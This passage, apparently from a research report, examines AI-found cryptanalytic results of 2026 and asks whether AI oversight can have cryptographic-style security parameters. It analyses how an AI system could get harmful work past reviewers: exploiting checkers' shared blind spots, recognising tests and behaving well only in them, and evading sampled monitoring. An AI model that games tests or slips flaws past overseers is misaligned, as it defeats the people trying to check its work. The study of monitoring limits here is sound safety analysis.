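The attack is a meet-in-the-middle attack. The attacker computes forwards from the original text and backwards from the encrypted text, stores the possible intermediate results in a large table, and looks for a match. The best earlier version, from 2013, required guessing nine bytes of key material. Mythos Preview devised a fingerprint of the intermediate result that is the same for all 256 values of one of those bytes, so the attacker no longer has to guess that byte. The fingerprint takes extra work to compute, but after further optimisations the net speedup is a factor of 200 to 800, which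 reduces the running time from 2⁹⁹ steps to between 2⁸⁹·³ and 2⁹¹·⁴.

The attack is still impractical because the attacker has to persuade the key's owner to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ chosen blocks, which would take 1.3 million years at 10¹⁸ blocks a second. Collecting that data remains the largest requirement, so the attack as a whole has not improved by the usual measure. A variant that needs less data reduces the largest requirement to 2⁹⁶·³, compared with 2⁹⁹ for the 2013 attack, a gain of 2.7 bits. Full AES, which has three more rounds, is unaffected.

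The researcher had to push the model harder here than with HAWK. In its first outputs, the model wrote that nobody could improve on the existing attacks, and in one it explained its failure with "there's nothing easy to find". The researcher insisted that it search for new ideas, then sent three more substantive prompts over the next three days, none containing any mathematics. The usage fees again came to about $100,000.

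Two Anthropic researchers, neither an expert in cryptography, spent far longer checking the method, taking nearly a month to become confident in it. Nobody can run the whole attack on the real cipher, so the team ran it in full only on a miniature cipher with a 24-bit key and measured separate parts of the attack on the real cipher. Matthew Green, a cryptographer who writes the blog Cryptography Engineering (2026), therefore doubts how real the speed-up is. He found the HAWK attack far more meaningful, though he noted that it too extended well-known tools and contained no fundamentally new mathematics.

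AI systems have made larger improvements to attacks on less famous ciphers. The best published attack on 13 rounds of LEA, an international standard for small devices, needed 2⁹⁸ pairs of texts and 2⁸⁶ work. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview reduced this to fewer than 2³⁰ texts and under an hour on a desktop computer. LEA has 24 rounds, so this attack doesn't break the full cipher. In a related benchmark, two Claude models independently broke the full design of SpoC, an encryption scheme that never became a deployed standard, by finding how to recover its 128-bit key with two queries. AI systems will probably find the most weaknesses in ciphers that few specialists have examined.

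### A proof about factoring

On 25 November Google published six mathematical papers by Cogentic, a system that coordinates many AI agents built on its Gemini 4 model. One concerns factoring, the problem RSA's security depends on. According to Exame (2026), Google's researchers built the system and gave it an initial prompt, and it then produced the proof without further human help. Some agents tried to construct proofs while others searched them for errors. Exame gives no figure for the cost.

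In the L-notation of the last section, the best proven running time for factoring had been L[1/2, 1] since Hendrik Lenstra and Carl Pomerance established it in 1992. Cogentic's paper claims L[1/3, 105]. Lowering the first number from 1/2 to 1/3 is a large asymptotic improvement.

The second number makes the result useless in practice. If we ignore the smaller terms in the formulas, the 1992 bound for a 2,048-bit number is about 2¹⁴⁶ steps, while the new one is about 2⁶⁴⁰⁰. Trying every divisor up to the square root would take about 2¹⁰²⁴ steps. The new bound is lower than the old one only for numbers of around 60 trillion bits or more, each of which would take more than seven terabytes to store.

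Defenders already account for the better growth rate. They set RSA key lengths by the number field sieve, whose heuristic running time has the same 1/3 and a second number of only about 1.9. Cogentic's paper claims to reach 1/3 without unproven assumptions. If the proof is right, it is a new theorem, but it doesn't give anyone a faster way to factor an RSA key. When the paper came out, Google said that the system had also written the proof in a form a computer can check, but Google had not yet released those files, so outsiders could not repeat the check.

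### Which number grows?

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices and credited the results to unreleased Claude models. The main paper concerns the lattice problems underlying ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the standards that NIST issued in 2024 to replace RSA and elliptic curves. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA produces signatures. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic had shared drafts with outside cryptographers and the US government on 16 November. It does not describe how far people guided the models or what the work cost.

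Both standards use module lattices, a kind of structured lattice. The numbers in a module lattice come in blocks, and a few numbers in each block determine the rest, so the designer doesn't have to store a large grid of numbers one by one, as an unstructured lattice requires. This makes keys smaller and arithmetic faster, but an attacker might exploit the pattern. The size of a module lattice depends on its degree n, which is the size of each block, and its rank k, which is roughly the number of blocks.

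Anthropic's algorithm needs a quantum computer and, for any fixed rank, takes n^O(log n) steps, where O(log n) means at most some constant times log n. This running time is quasi-polynomial, meaning that the exponent keeps rising, but very slowly. If the constant is 1 and the logarithm is to base 2, the attack takes 2⁶⁴ steps at n = 256, 2⁸¹ at n = 512 and 2¹⁰⁰ at n = 1,024. Doubling n from 512 to 1,024 therefore adds only 19 bits of security, whereas it would add 512 bits against an attack that takes 2ⁿ steps.

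An attack that takes n^log n time is still not efficient by the formal definition. The standard adversary runs in polynomial time, and n^log n eventually exceeds every polynomial. The attack therefore doesn't refute the claim that no polynomial-time adversary can break these schemes, even though increasing n now adds much less security than it was supposed to.

The rank k matters even more. The full running time is n^(poly(k) · log n), where poly(k) is some polynomial in the rank, so raising the rank multiplies the exponent. If poly(k) were k², for example, the attack at n = 256 would take 2²⁵⁶ steps at rank 2, 2⁵⁷⁶ at rank 3 and 2¹⁰²⁴ at rank 4.

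ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 at every security level and raise the rank k instead. In ML-KEM, the three levels use ranks 2, 3 and 4. The new result describes what happens as n grows with k fixed, but moving to a higher level of ML-KEM raises k with n fixed, and the computation the new attack needs then grows very quickly. An asymptotic statement therefore depends on which parameter grows, and this attack happens to scale poorly in the one the designers chose to raise.

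This protection is not guaranteed, though. Tsai (2026), in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who thinks that the effect on such schemes might depend strongly on whether someone can improve the dependence on rank. FN-DSA, a third lattice scheme in NIST's programme, does reach its higher security level by raising the degree, from 512 to 1,024. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) concludes that the result breaks none of the three schemes but that cryptographers should reassess the key strengths of all of them.

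### What the reviewers and NIST concluded

The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 cryptographers, had formed just before the release to assess such discoveries. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concluded that the new algorithm needs vastly more computation against ML-KEM and ML-DSA than the best earlier attacks, which are themselves far out of reach. The panel called the scale "galactic". Even under assumptions that favour the attacker, 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall far short of what the attack needs against the smallest versions of these schemes. The panel used AI models to help reduce the attack's computation as far as it could before making its estimate.

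The panel expects somebody to improve the attack soon but leaves open whether any improvement will reach the sizes in use. It advised organisations to keep moving to post-quantum schemes, since a quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic curves with far fewer operations than this attack requires. It also advised users of the NIST standards to choose the highest security level each application can support, which makes sense given the mathematics above, because higher levels of ML-KEM have a higher rank.

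Anthropic reported that it tried and failed to extend the method into a practical threat. It still rates ML-KEM and ML-DSA among the strongest public-key schemes, but said the result had lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, according to The Block's *A complete nothingburger* (2026). The papers do not support the unconfirmed rumours about RSA, and researchers say the findings do not threaten RSA, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026).

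On 3 December NIST (2026) said that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It urged organisations to adopt them faster, starting with high-risk systems. It also said it was "prudent and urgent" for NIST and the cryptography community to re-evaluate their projections, given the analytic tools that AI now provides.

Anthropic published machine-checked proofs of its results, as Anews' *Anthropics AI finds weak spot in future encryption* (2026) notes, so outsiders can check the theory. But no existing machine can run the algorithm, so the estimate of the resources it would need rests on calculation alone. With HAWK, by contrast, anyone could run the attack on the small version and had to calculate only the resources needed for larger ones.

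### A report about the Exponential Time Hypothesis

A footnote in the panel's assessment refers to a potentially more far-reaching result, "OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis", and to recent attacks on structured lattices that use it. These attacks run on ordinary computers and are separate from Anthropic's.

The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of n true-or-false variables satisfies every condition in a list, where each condition involves at most three variables. Trying every assignment takes about 2ⁿ steps. Researchers have found faster methods, but the hypothesis is that every method needs at least 2^(δn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed δ greater than zero. Computer scientists have used it for decades to argue that many other problems are hard. A refutation would mean that for every δ greater than zero, however small,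 some algorithm beats 2^(δn).

That would be a striking failure of a widely trusted assumption, but 3-SAT could still be far beyond polynomial time. The panel describes the resulting lattice attacks only as "slightly subexponential" and gives no running times or key sizes. Such an attack can easily be useless in practice. If an old attack takes 2ⁿ steps and a new one takes 2^(20n / log₂ n), the new one is faster only when log₂ n exceeds 20, so n must be above a million. The panel mentions the refutation only in passing, so it is too early to conclude much from it. It does mean that Anthropic's failure to find better classical attacks on lattices doesn't settle whether they exist, even asymptotically.

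### What a hardness assumption records

*Formalizing Human Ignorance*, a 2006 paper by the cryptographer Phillip Rogaway, deals with functions like SHA-1 that compute a short fingerprint of a file. There are more possible files than fingerprints, so two files with the same fingerprint must exist, and so must a very short program that prints them. The claim that no efficient algorithm can find a matching pair is therefore false for any one fixed function. Users rely on the weaker claim that no human being knows such a program.

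Factoring and lattice problems are different, because an attacker has to solve new instances and can't print a stored answer. These problems may well be hard, but the evidence is a long record of failed attempts, which is only as strong as the search was thorough. Green argues that too few people have studied the handful of problems on which public-key cryptography depends, even old ones like RSA's, for anyone to be certain that no good attacks remain. The HAWK result supports him, because two rounds of expert review had missed a symmetry that known methods could have found.

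Faster computers only run the known attacks sooner, but on this view AI systems threaten the hardness assumptions themselves, because they may discover that a problem is easier than anyone thought. Human researchers made such a discovery in 2022 about SIKE, another candidate in NIST's process. It had reached the fourth round, and their attack broke it in about an hour on a laptop.

Some of the November results favor defenders, however. Anthropic reported no improvement in quantum attacks on unstructured lattices, and no improvement in classical attacks on any mainstream lattice scheme. Its other three papers strengthened the theoretical case for unstructured lattices. The panel regards this as meaningful evidence that mainstream unstructured-lattice schemes are secure. Users who want that added confidence would have to accept slower schemes with larger keys.

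That evidence varies in quality. A proof that breaking one problem would also solve another remains valid whatever the next model can do. A failed search is much weaker evidence, because it depends on who searched and how hard. Mythos Preview's first reports on AES would have seemed reassuring if the researcher had stopped there, but the same model found a better attack within days of being told to keep looking. The details the panel asked AI companies to publish, including what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent, are therefore as important as the attacks themselves.

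Assumptions that survive this kind of search will be better tested, and Green thinks the timing could hardly be better, since the world is choosing new public-key schemes anyway. But they will have been tested only against the models that did the searching. A developer who makes those models more capable each year cannot treat last year's failure to find an attack as a fixed bound.

### Replacing a scheme that fails

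When an assumption fails, cryptographers can switch to another scheme. NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) defines crypto agility as the capabilities needed to replace algorithms in software, hardware and infrastructure while preserving security and keeping systems running. NIST has also selected HQC, a key-agreement scheme built on different mathematics, as a backup for ML-KEM.

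Agility helps only if the defender learns of the attack and acts in time. Under a US government memo of June 2026, agencies have until the end of 2030 to move their most important systems to post-quantum key agreement, until the end of 2031 for signatures, and until 2035 for most of the rest, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. The HAWK attack took 60 hours to find. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so its withdrawal didn't affect users, but a similar discovery about a widely used scheme would leave users exposed for years, even if every organisation started replacing it immediately.

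In 2026, Anthropic warned HAWK's designers weeks before publication and gave reviewers two weeks with the lattice papers. But Birch (2026), in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, points out that an attacker who could break an important system would have strong reasons to keep it secret, as British intelligence tried to do in 1917 when it was reading German codes. Replacing a scheme also doesn't protect messages that an attacker has already copied.

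Hybrid schemes deal with some of these problems in advance. Two computers agree on one secret with ML-KEM and another with a different system, such as an elliptic-curve one, and then derive the message key from both. An attacker has to recover both secrets, so a recorded message stays safe if either system remains unbroken. If each system has a 10 per cent chance of failing over thirty years, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1 per cent.

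The assumption that the two schemes fail independently is the weak point when the attacker is a general research system. Human specialists tend to work on one family of problems, whereas a more able model may improve against several at once. In the last two weeks of July 2026, AI-assisted work produced results against lattice signatures, shortened block ciphers and McEliece, which, like HQC, rests on error-correcting codes. None of these results broke a deployed scheme, and the McEliece attack recovered only challenge keys. But a defender who multiplies two small probabilities of failure assumes that one advance won't affect both schemes, and general improvement in AI makes that harder to justify. The hybrid is still better than either scheme alone, because it fails only if both do.

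### A useless attack that would still end the race

A polynomial-time attack would break a scheme under the asymptotic definition, but it might be too slow to decrypt even one message. The hypothetical n¹⁰-step factoring method from the last section needs (2¹¹)¹⁰ = 2¹¹⁰ steps at n = 2,048, so owners of 2,048-bit keys could keep using them.

Users would have to do much more work the next time they wanted a bigger security margin. Against this attack, 128 bits of security takes a key of about 7,100 bits, and 256 bits of security takes a key of about 51 million bits. If honest users' work grows with the cube of the key length, the first key requires 42 times the original work and the second some 15 trillion times.

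The better attack on HAWK, by contrast, still takes exponential time, so it makes almost no difference in the asymptotic theory, but it removed enough security at practical sizes to make the scheme uncompetitive. AES does not fit the asymptotic theory at all, because it is a single design with three fixed key lengths and has no n that can grow without limit.

| Result of 2026 | Asymptotic change | Concrete change |
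|---|---|---|
| HAWK, July | Still exponential, with about half as many dimensions to search | HAWK-512 falls from 150 to 108 bits and HAWK-1024 from 288 to 182; designers withdrew it |
| Seven-round AES-128, July | None, because the cipher has a fixed size | Running time falls 200 to 800 times; the attack still needs 2¹⁰⁵ chosen blocks, and full AES is unaffected |
| Factoring, November | Proven bound falls from L[1/2, 1] to L[1/3, 105], if the proof holds | None for RSA keys |
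| Module lattices, November | Quantum attack becomes quasi-polynomial in the degree at fixed rank | None for ML-KEM or ML-DSA, where older attacks remain far cheaper |

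## Can an AI system be given a polynomial-time bound or a security parameter?

Under a cryptographic guarantee, every attacker in some class has at most a small probability of winning a stated game, and this limit shrinks as the security parameter n grows. To give AI oversight a guarantee of this form, a developer would have to define the game, the class of attackers and n. The game is much easier to define than the other two. In it, an AI system receives a task and returns some work, such as a piece of software, and the overseer accepts or rejects it. The system wins if the overseer accepts work that does harm.

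### Every AI system runs in polynomial time

Cryptographers usually take the class to be all polynomial-time algorithms. Polynomial time describes how running time grows with n, but an AI system in use is a fixed program with a fixed computing budget. A language model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter (a number set by training) for each token (a word or part of one) it writes. A model with eight billion parameters needs about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations to write a million tokens, and a model a hundred times larger needs about 1.6 × 10¹⁸. Both models belong to the class, as does every other system anyone can afford to run.

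We therefore can't infer anything about a model's ability from the fact that it runs in polynomial time. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested eight models, all of which run in polynomial time, on picking the better of two responses in 400 pairs with known answers. Guessing would score 50 per cent. Five small open models averaged 66 per cent, and three leading commercial models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, averaged 92 per cent.

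A concrete bound on the number of operations does little better. The two models in the first example use about 2⁵⁴ and 2⁶⁰ operations, so a limit of 2⁸⁰ would admit both. The gap is less than seven bits, so a cipher's user could offset it by adding seven bits to the key. But two models of the same size take the same number of operations to run, and one may be far more able because its developer trained it better. The number of operations measures how long an attacker can search, but is a poor guide to what a trained system has already learned to do.

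Cryptographic guarantees cover every polynomial-time attacker, but a guarantee that broad would usually be false for oversight. If an overseer would accept even one harmful piece of software, a short program that prints that software wins every time and runs almost instantly. Rogaway made the same point about hash functions. Encryption avoids the problem because the defender draws a new random key for each game, so nobody can write the key into a program beforehand. An overseer whose blind spots stay the same from game to game has no equivalent protection. They are safe only until somebody finds an output that fools them, and a more capable system is better at finding one.

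### Limits on what one model can compute

Sikka and Sikka (2025) look for a narrower limit in how language models work. In *Hallucination Stations*, they argue that a model can neither carry out a task beyond a certain complexity nor check that the result is accurate, because the task needs more computation than the model does when it runs.

This limit applies to a model working alone, and developers now routinely give models tools and memory. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a single transformer (the type of network behind most language models) with fixed numerical precision cannot master arithmetic on inputs of every length. It also proves that an agent with modules for deciding, executing and remembering can match any computer program. A model that can write and run programs is therefore not bound by this limit.

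Iris van Rooij and colleagues claimed in 2024 that nobody can produce general intelligence by machine learning because the learning problem is intractable. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) identifies a gap in the proof. The informal claim is about the distribution of situations and behaviours that people produce, but the proof works only if the distribution can be arbitrary. A problem that is intractable in general can still have easy cases, and learning human behaviour may be one of them.

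### Does complexity bind every intelligence?

In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, the technologist Ramez Naam argues more broadly that hard problems stay hard whoever tries to solve them, so even a very intelligent system would gain little. He notes that computing power per dollar has grown trillions of times since computational chemistry began in the 1950s, yet modelling molecules exactly is still out of reach. He applies the same reasoning to AI systems that design their successors. If the effort required grows with the square of the intelligence produced, an AI twice as intelligent as its makers could design a successor only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself, because doubling the effort multiplies the result by only √2.

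In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern Branwen replies to the last point that the AI could copy itself and get a successor 100 per cent as intelligent. He then breaks the general argument into steps. In that argument, most tasks that matter belong to hard classes, such as the NP-hard problems, for which nobody knows a polynomial-time method. Agents can solve such problems only at small sizes, so the best agent solves only slightly larger ones than its rivals. It therefore earns only slightly more, and the long-run effect is small. The conclusion needs every step, and Gwern thinks each one is doubtful or false.

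His most important reply is that the hardness results concern the worst case. They rule out a fast method that solves every instance exactly, but not one that solves most of the instances people meet. The travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a list of cities, is NP-hard, yet researchers have found the exact shortest route through 85,900 locations. An agent can also accept an approximate answer. By 2007 researchers had a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474 per cent of the shortest possible. Or the agent can change the problem. For example, a warehouse robot that navigates badly does well once someone sticks barcodes on the floor.

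Gwern adds that complexity theory ignores constant factors, so two agents facing the same growth rate can still differ a thousandfold in speed. This reply is weaker than the others, because if a problem really takes 2ⁿ steps, a thousandfold speed-up lets the faster agent solve instances only ten units larger, which is why longer keys work. His point that small advantages add up is stronger. At the ratings he uses, the chess program Komodo would score about 94 per cent in single games against Magnus Carlsen. If we treat that as its chance of winning each game, it would win about 99.8 per cent of five-game matches.

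The commenter lazygraduatestudent, who studies complexity theory, objects that many problems are hard in practice as well as in theory, and that AI systems may never be able to predict chaotic systems very accurately. But the commenter does not find this reassuring about the danger from AI. Scott Aaronson, whom Gwern quotes, explains that robots trying to defeat humanity would not have to solve every NP problem quickly. They would only need imperfect rules of thumb that are better than ours.

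None of this implies that ciphers will fail. Lance Fortnow's *Fifty Years of P vs. NP and the Possibility of the Impossible* (Computational Complexity, 2021) describes Optiland, a world where computers solve many of the toughest NP-complete problems in practice while cryptography survives. Both are possible because cryptographers generate random instances from a family of problems that has resisted attack. Nobody chose delivery routes and factory schedules for their difficulty, and they have structure that a clever method can use.

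### Harm without a hard problem

Cryptographers can rely on hard problems because their security games force the attacker to solve one. Even so, real attackers often avoid the problem by using methods the game doesn't model. *Complexity no Bar to AI* lists some that the US National Security Agency used, according to leaked documents, including planting hardware in computers intercepted in the post, tapping cables between data centres and obtaining keys by legal order. The difficulty of factoring is often among the least important influences on a system's security.

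A supervised AI system may not have to solve a hard problem. Suppose it writes payment software and leaves out the check that a transfer is positive, so that a customer can enter a transfer of minus £1,000 and receive the money. Leaving out the check takes less work than including it, and the system wins the game if a tired reviewer doesn't notice.

Proving such a review secure in the cryptographic sense would require showing how to turn any system that gets flaws past the reviewer into a fast method for factoring or solving some other hard problem. It is hard to see how a missed line of code could yield such a method. A cipher's designer decides what the attacker must compute, but no one has that control over the ways of doing harm in the world.

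### More test cases

Raising a security parameter such as key length adds little computation for the defender but much more for the attacker. When developers check an AI system, they can raise several numbers, most obviously the number of tests.

Suppose a system passes N independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ᴺ. *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet* (2010) explains that the 95 per cent upper limit on p is the value that makes this probability 0.05. Taking logarithms gives N × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is about 3/N.

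A developer who wants to halve the limit must therefore double the number of tests. Three thousand clean tests give a limit of one failure in a thousand, and three million give one in a million. If each test costs a cent, those cost $30 and $30,000. A limit of 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion, would take 3.3 trillion tests and $33 billion. Lengthening a key from 40 to 80 bits reduces the chance of guessing it in one try from 2⁻⁴⁰ to 2⁻⁸⁰. A developer would need about 3.6 × 10²⁴ tests to match that.

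Raising confidence in a limit on the failure rate takes far fewer tests than lowering the limit. With a limit of one in a thousand, going from 95 to 99.9 per cent confidence takes about 6,900 tests instead of 3,000, and each further halving of the remaining doubt takes only about 700 more. So confidence behaves rather like a security parameter. But raising it only makes the developer more certain that the system fails at most once in a thousand uses, which may still mean a thousand failures in a million uses.

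The rule also assumes that failures in use come from the same process as failures in tests. The rule is well known in medicine, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons, who might otherwise take a run of operations without a complication as proof of safety. Patients don't choose when to have complications, but an AI system that recognises tests and behaves well in them would break the assumption. Passing three million tests might be no harder for such a system than passing three thousand, so adding tests would make more work for the defender without making the attacker's task harder.

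### More checkers

Adding checkers looks more promising. If each checker misses 20 per cent of harmful outputs, and their misses are independent, the probability that ten checkers all miss the same harmful output is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. The number of checkers would then be a true security parameter, because each extra checker adds the same amount of work and divides the chance of a miss by five, a gain of 2.3 bits.

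The calculation fails if the checkers share a blind spot. Suppose each checker misses 20 per cent of harmful outputs, including 5 per cent that all of them miss, and their misses among the rest are independent. Adding more checkers then can't reduce the share of harmful outputs that every checker misses below 5 per cent.

| Checkers | All miss, if independent | All miss, with a shared 5 per cent blind spot |
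|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 7.4% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 5.4% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 5.01% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 5.00% |

Adding more checkers after the third hardly helps. The 5 per cent figure applies only to harmful outputs that arise at random. An adversary that knew the blind spot could put every harmful output there and get them all past any number of checkers.

Software engineers met this problem decades ago, when they tried to make programs reliable by having separate teams write several versions and taking a vote among their outputs. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of a missile-defence program, written independently by students at two universities, and found that the versions failed together far more often than expected by chance. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, with AI systems as the programmers.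 They ran 48 programs, written in three languages by agents from several companies, on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

Voting still reduced failures about threefold. Over the million inputs, a single program failed 387 times on average, and a group of three failed 131 times. If the programs had failed independently at the same average rate, a group of three would have failed less than once, which is the several-hundredfold reduction expected from the exponential argument.

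Different AI models make the same mistakes in other work too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, whereas random choices among the wrong options would have matched 33 per cent of the time. In another set of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. The more accurate the two models were, the more their errors coincided, even when they came from different companies.

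### Do better models make better panels?

The trend with accuracy is especially worrying for a developer who plans to check each generation of models with other models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) studied this trend. Two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82 per cent of questions by chance, so raw agreement exaggerates how alike accurate models are. The paper's measure, CAPA, corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then dividing by the largest value that difference could take. CAPA is 0 for independent models and 1 for complete agreement. It also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gives to each answer.

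"Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight" sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. On both question sets, CAPA, a measure of how similar two models' mistakes are, rose with accuracy. The harder questions explained little of the rise. If this continues, the judgements of a panel drawn from each year's best models will become less independent over time.

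Goel and colleagues also found that models judging other models' answers favour those similar to themselves. Nine models judged the written answers of 39 models to 8,707 questions without seeing the correct answers. Their scores correlated strongly with the similarity between judge and model, at 0.84 on average. Much of that reflects accuracy, since better models resemble good judges, but controlling for accuracy still left a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 for every judge. One judge from the Qwen family rated a small Qwen model 71 per cent correct and a larger Llama model 67 per cent, although the Qwen model had scored 41 per cent on the multiple-choice version and the Llama model 51. In a separate experiment, strong models improved more from training on a weaker model's answers when the two were less alike. As Goel and colleagues acknowledge, these are correlations on questions with fixed answers.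 They don't establish what makes the models alike, or how alike the models would be in reviewing long pieces of work.

Later tests with newer models have mostly confirmed the pattern. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the errors of the three leading commercial models had an average correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.20 for the five small open models. The pattern was less consistent on a second set of questions, about safety, where the errors of three Gemini models were barely more correlated than those of the small models.

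A standard formula converts such correlations into an equivalent number of independent checkers. If the errors of k checkers have average correlation ρ, the checkers carry as much statistical information as k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.56, three models are equivalent to about 1.4. As k grows, the result approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models from seven families, which made them equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, a hundred models would be equivalent to only 2.5. The formula describes how much an average of the votes varies and cannot predict how often every checker misses the same flaw, so that rate needs to be measured separately.

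Kohli made such a measurement by asking nine models whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. The resulting 5.1 per cent is close to the 5 per cent in the table above, but it probably overstates the blind spot, because "wrong" meant disagreeing with the majority of 100 people and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed.

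Other measurements are lower. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models answered 160 of some 12,000 questions (1.3 per cent) incorrectly. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that every model failed on 1.6 per cent of questions. In that test, a majority vote of 15 models scored lower than the best single model (84.3 against 90.5 per cent) because the models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. Even the lowest of these figures limits a panel to six or seven bits of security, however many models it includes.

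A developer could make better use of the panel by letting any one checker block an output, instead of taking a vote. This catches every flaw outside the checkers' shared blind spot, but it also blocks more good outputs. If each of ten checkers independently objects to 5 per cent of good outputs, the panel blocks about 40 per cent of them.

Choosing less similar checkers helps more than adding similar ones. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading commercial models and those of small open ones. Adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones made it equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. But the larger panel's majority vote was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. The checkers whose mistakes differed most from those of the best models also made the most mistakes.

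Human forecasters' errors are less correlated than those of AI models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.77 among the errors of three models on 568 forecasting questions, and quotes a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. Adding a person to a panel would therefore add more independence than adding another model, but people are slower and more expensive.

### Longer reviews and larger overseers

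A longer review would work like a longer key if each extra hour caught half of the remaining flaws, so that ten hours left about one flaw in a thousand. Extra time does help a reviewer who was careless or in a hurry. But reviewers also miss flaws because they don't know that a certain function behaves oddly, or because they can't follow an argument, and they will still miss those flaws after ten hours.

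Time also limits how much of a system's work people can inspect. Suppose a reviewer inspects a random 10 per cent of a system's actions and always recognises a harmful one. A system that needs 20 harmful actions to reach its goal escapes notice with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. If it needs 100, the chance is about one in 38,000. The chance of escape falls exponentially with the number of harmful actions, which favours the defender, but the attacker chooses that number. A system that needs only one harmful action escapes 90 per cent of the time. To halve that chance, the reviewer has to inspect 55 per cent of the actions, more than five times as many.

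The remaining candidate for a security parameter is the size of the overseer, when the overseer is itself a model. A developer can replace it with a model that takes ten times as much compute to run, but nothing suggests that this makes it even ten times harder to fool, let alone more. A longer key widens the gap between the honest user's work and the attacker's. Enlarging the system and its overseer together need not widen the gap between them if they are models of the same kind, because their abilities grow with compute along the same curve.

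A larger overseer of the same kind may also share the smaller system's mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes the danger that, when models build, defend and test the same software, the builder introduces flaws from their common blind spot, the defender misses them and the tester never looks for them. Kim and colleagues observed part of this effect when they used one model's answers to mark other models. It overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked their shared mistakes as correct. It understated the accuracy of stronger models because it marked their right answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong itself.

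### Who benefits from growth

Faster computers can leave cryptographic defenders better off, but when an AI developer trains a larger model, the same training produces both a more useful assistant and a more capable potential adversary. Keeping the current model would stop the adversary from becoming more capable, but the developer would also give up the more useful assistant.

Using a copy of the new model as the overseer makes the overseer as capable as the system, but if the developer doubts whether the new model is trustworthy, the doubt applies to both copies. An older model may be easier to trust, but its ability is fixed, so the gap between it and each new system grows.

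Human overseers' capacity does not grow with n. In the cryptographic definition, honest users may take more steps as n increases, and their computers carry out these steps. A person who reads 250 words a minute gets through 120,000 words in an eight-hour day, whatever the system's size. A system that writes 100 words a second produces as much in 20 minutes, so if it runs around the clock, reading everything it writes would take 72 people for each copy of the system.

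More reviewers can handle the volume, at a cost that rises in proportion. They can't make up for a lack of understanding in the same way, because a hundred reviewers who can't follow a proof are likely to miss the same error. Spending ten times as much on human review therefore buys at most about ten times as much checking. That could still deter an attacker whose costs rise as fast, but the defender's lead stays a fixed size, and a large enough improvement in the system can overcome it.

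## How does cryptography manage where the defender has only a modest lead?

In most modern encryption, the defender's lead grows exponentially with key length, so a few more key bits offset a much faster attacker. But cryptographers have built systems in which the defender's lead is small, or in which safety depends on how the attacker's resources compare with the defender's. Examples include a method of agreeing on keys in public, a method of storing passwords, and the digital currency Bitcoin. Each relies on some form of relative bound, and some of these bounds have held better than others.

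### Merkle's puzzles

In 1974 Ralph Merkle, a student at Berkeley, asked whether two people could agree on a secret key if they shared no secret beforehand and an enemy heard everything they sent. He proposed a method as a course project, but the instructor preferred Merkle's other idea, on data compression, and Merkle dropped the course. A journal's reviewer later rejected his paper as "not in the mainstream of present cryptography thinking", and the journal didn't publish it until 1978.

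*Secure Communications Over Insecure Channels* (Merkle, 1978) describes a method that uses puzzles, which are encrypted messages that the recipient is meant to break. Suppose Alice and Bob want a shared key, Eve is listening, and everyone knows a number n.

1. Alice makes n puzzles. Each contains a random identifier, a random secret key and a constant that everyone knows. She encrypts each puzzle with a weak key drawn from only n possibilities and sends them all to Bob.
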